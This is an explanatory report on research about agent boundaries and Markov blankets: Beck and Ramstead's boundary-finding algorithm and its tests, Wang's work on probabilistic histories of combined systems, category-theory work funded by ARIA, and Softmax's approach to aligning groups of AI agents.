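Virgo and colleagues say that the August paper also arose partly from an effort to remove the approximations and technical assumptions behind Friston's 2019 account of the free energy principle. Friston's account includes a map from internal to external states that resembles ψ, and it derives the map from a steady state much as Virgo and colleagues derive ψ from R. They do not know whether the resemblance reflects a precise connection. If it does, the theorem could let alignment researchers approach the free energy principle without several of the assumptions Baltieri listed in 2023.

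### Finding boundaries that move

Beck and Ramstead worked on how to find a system's boundary, a problem that the regulator theorem leaves to the observer. In their view, research on the free energy principle had mostly assumed a Markov blanket instead of looking for one, and had treated blankets as fixed, which encouraged critics to think that a flame or an animal could not have one.

Beck and Ramstead start from the same pattern of influence as Critch, but they don't separate perception from action. From this pattern, it follows that the inside and outside are independent once the entire history of the boundary is known. Using histories removes the need for a steady state, and for the conjecture in Baltieri's list that independence in the steady state corresponds to a lack of direct influence. They point out that a system with a blanket in its dynamics usually has none in its steady state.

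The algorithm receives a recording of many small elements, such as the temperature and fuel at each point along a fuse, and works as follows:

1. It assumes three sets of hidden variables that summarise the environment, the boundary and the object, with no direct influence between object and environment.
2. It gives every element a label at every moment: environment, boundary or object. Labels can change, but an element can pass between object and environment only by first becoming part of the boundary.
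3. It alternates between improving the labels and improving the summaries, and also adjusts the rules by which both change.
4. It favours explanations in which the whole system follows simple rules.

The last step is needed because most systems can be divided in an enormous number of ways. According to Beck and Ramstead, finding a blanket shows only that one such division is possible. They chose to select the simplest division, and they do not claim that it has any deeper significance.

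They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each of their four tests and reported the run with the best score.

| Test | What the algorithm labelled as an object | What it labelled as a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle with five balls | The swinging balls, on whichever side they were | Balls that briefly sped up in a collision |
| A burning fuse | The flame | The front and back of the burning zone |
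| The Lorenz attractor, a point that circles two loops chaotically | The point while it was near one loop | The passage between the loops |
| A simulated cell | Parts of the cell, at different stages | The boundary of each part |

In Newton's cradle, balls hanging in a row pass momentum along the row. An older method with fixed labels always found a single object around the middle ball, no matter how many balls were swinging. The new algorithm tracked the motion from one side to the other. It often found a second solution too, with the stationary balls as the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both descriptions of the toy are sensible, which is a problem for anyone who wants the data to determine a single boundary.

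For the fuse, Beck and Ramstead used 200 simulated flames, recorded at 200 positions and 800 moments. The labels moved with the flame and disappeared when it went out. Biehl had wanted to describe temporary, travelling things of this sort. Other runs sometimes labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these scored worse.

The cell came from Particle Lenia, a relative of the simulated patterns Baltieri had marked with question marks in his Oxford slides. A random soup of particles formed a nucleus and a membrane, which later grew rotating arms. The algorithm could use up to eleven objects and found five: the disordered soup, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It seems to have counted one membrane as two objects because the membrane's behaviour changed. A safety system that counted people this way might lose track of someone who grew up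 or fell ill.

The algorithm partly addresses the objection in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*. Demski's grasshopper was a problem because a fixed blanket had to cover every place it might hop to. The algorithm infers the labels from the whole recording, so nobody has to know the path in advance. This would suit Dalrymple's safety plan, in which a program checks complete predicted courses of events. A recording of the two gliders would also contain the history that Biehl's single grid lacked, though Beck and Ramstead did not test the algorithm on the Game of Life.

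Beck and Ramstead's algorithm finds objects, only some of which are agents. It also treats two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave alike over time, whatever is inside, so replacing a person's mind with a program that produced identical behaviour would leave the type unchanged. Critch's definition includes the viscera, or interior, in the decision-making process that a boundary is supposed to protect, which gives some basis for objecting to the replacement.

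Beck and Demski may have discussed moving agents in Austin, but no record shows it. Only Friston appears in the paper's acknowledgments, and both its authors worked on the free energy principle. The paper is a workshop participant's contribution to active inference rather than a collaboration between the traditions.

*Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, an alignment post from December 2025, also proposes a way to find agents in raw data. It credits Wentworth and others in agent foundations with modelling an agent by the boundary that shields its inner states. Because a fixed set of raw measurements cannot form a blanket around something that moves, the post suggests looking for properties that stay the same as the agent moves, perhaps with Slot Attention, a neural network method that separates a scene into objects. The post also says that every real boundary leaks and that the only true physical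 blanket is the light cone, which marks how far any influence can travel at the speed of light.

This is why Critch measures leakage instead of forbidding it. The post draws on ideas that were public before the workshops, so a link to the meetings is plausible but not established.

### Histories that involve chance

Wang wanted to work out the possible histories of a combined system from those of its parts. Wang describes a history by the joint probabilities of everything that has happened so far, because probabilities for each separate moment are not enough. For example, if one machine tosses a fair coin at every step and another tosses it once and shows that result forever, each shows heads with probability 1/2 at any one step. Over ten steps, the first shows only heads with probability 1/1,024, and the second with probability 1/2.

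To connect a system to something else, Wang assumes that the system's inside is independent of inputs from further out, given what has passed through the interface between them. This makes the interface a Markov blanket by assumption, so a combined history cannot include a boundary violation.

Another gap in the draft was that the combined history for ten steps could contradict the one for the first nine, even when the histories of the parts were consistent. Wang noted that simple examples of this exist and hoped to find natural conditions that would exclude them.

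Time in this theory can be any directed acyclic graph, a network of moments connected by arrows that never form a loop, rather than only a sequence of equal steps. Dalrymple had similarly preferred a partial causal order to Critch's single clock. The idea of using graphs came from Owen Lynch, whom Wang thanks along with David Jaz Myers.

These names suggest that the draft originated outside the boundaries workshops. Wang took its main question from Myers's unfinished book on categorical systems theory. Myers and Lynch had both attended the Oxford–Topos meeting in March 2024, a month before Berkeley, where Lynch's group worked on the random behaviour of systems. According to Topos Institute, the group found a promising definition using quasi-Borel spaces, a setting for probability theory, and hoped that a paper might follow. When Wang announced the draft, one open question concerned the same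 spaces. Wang is not known to have attended either meeting, but the draft is closer to the Oxford group's work than to anything known about the small nondeterminism group in Berkeley.

Dalrymple had already written about the question with Lynch eight months before the Austin workshop. *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (davidad and Lynch, 2023) listed nondeterminism among eight features that a mathematical framework for complex systems should handle. Dalrymple and Lynch distinguished nondeterminism from randomness with the example of chess, where it makes no sense to assign exact probabilities to the state of an opponent's brain. They expected a good solution to fit Myers's framework and thought the whole programme could supply decades of work.

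davidad and Lynch also wanted to keep different kinds of model separate and translate between them formally. The theme that Baltieri, Fong and Miyazono discussed after Berkeley added boundary violations to this existing plan.

Funding gave category theorists another reason to work on these questions. Lakin reported in April 2024 that Safeguarded AI would have more than $74 million over four years, roughly a thousand times what he had expected the Berkeley workshop to cost. Wang names safer AI as a hypothetical use of this kind of modelling, citing Dalrymple's description of the programme. ARIA, the agency behind Safeguarded AI, also funded Capucci's work on the two regulator papers. The slides for *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Capucci, 2025) list Capucci as an "ARIA Creator" but do not specify which of the agency's programmes paid.

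Work also continued on the framework that Libkind's group had proposed in Berkeley. According to LocalCharts, Capucci and Myers were already working on it before the Oxford meeting, so this too began independently of the boundaries workshops. In August 2026, *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (Nachmany, 2026) connected the framework to hyperdoctrines, structures from mathematical logic that specify which statements one can make about each kind of thing. Nachmany related these to "systems with certificates", which allow formal verification, and sketched a plan to extend the method to other logics. Dalrymple's safety plan needs proofs about models built from many parts, and a theory of systems with certificates looks like a step towards them.

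### Softmax

Softmax has a more direct personal link to Austin through Goldstein, who co-founded it with Emmett Shear, its chief executive, and David Bloomin, an engineer. Shear had paid for ACT2Infer, the September 2024 workshop that Goldstein attended, so the two probably knew each other by then. Shear was not in Austin, and there is no evidence that the workshop there brought them together. Goldstein has since become a board member and "founder emeritus".

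Before co-founding the company, Goldstein studied cell signalling and simple forms of cognition in Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University. Lakin had wanted such expertise at the Austin workshop and had recommended Levin's work. Softmax gives no dates for Goldstein's time in the laboratory, but the Austin participants may well have included someone who knew cell biology.

The company credits Goldstein with bringing the idea of "organic alignment" into its research on groups of AI agents. In *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, an interview published by the venture capital firm a16z, Shear argues that attempts to control and steer AI systems are fatally flawed. He wants to teach these systems to care about humans, and thinks a safe system must be able to refuse harmful requests. His technical approach uses simulations of many agents.

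Shear's approach differs greatly from Dalrymple's, in which a system may carry out a plan only after a program has proved the plan safe. It is closer to Critch's guess that norms of respect for boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems form colonies. Simulated agents would be a good way to test that guess. In a small enough simulation, researchers could record the complete state of the world and directly calculate infiltration as Critch defines it, which nobody can do for a real person. They could then check whether agents that learned to cooperate also infiltrated each other less.
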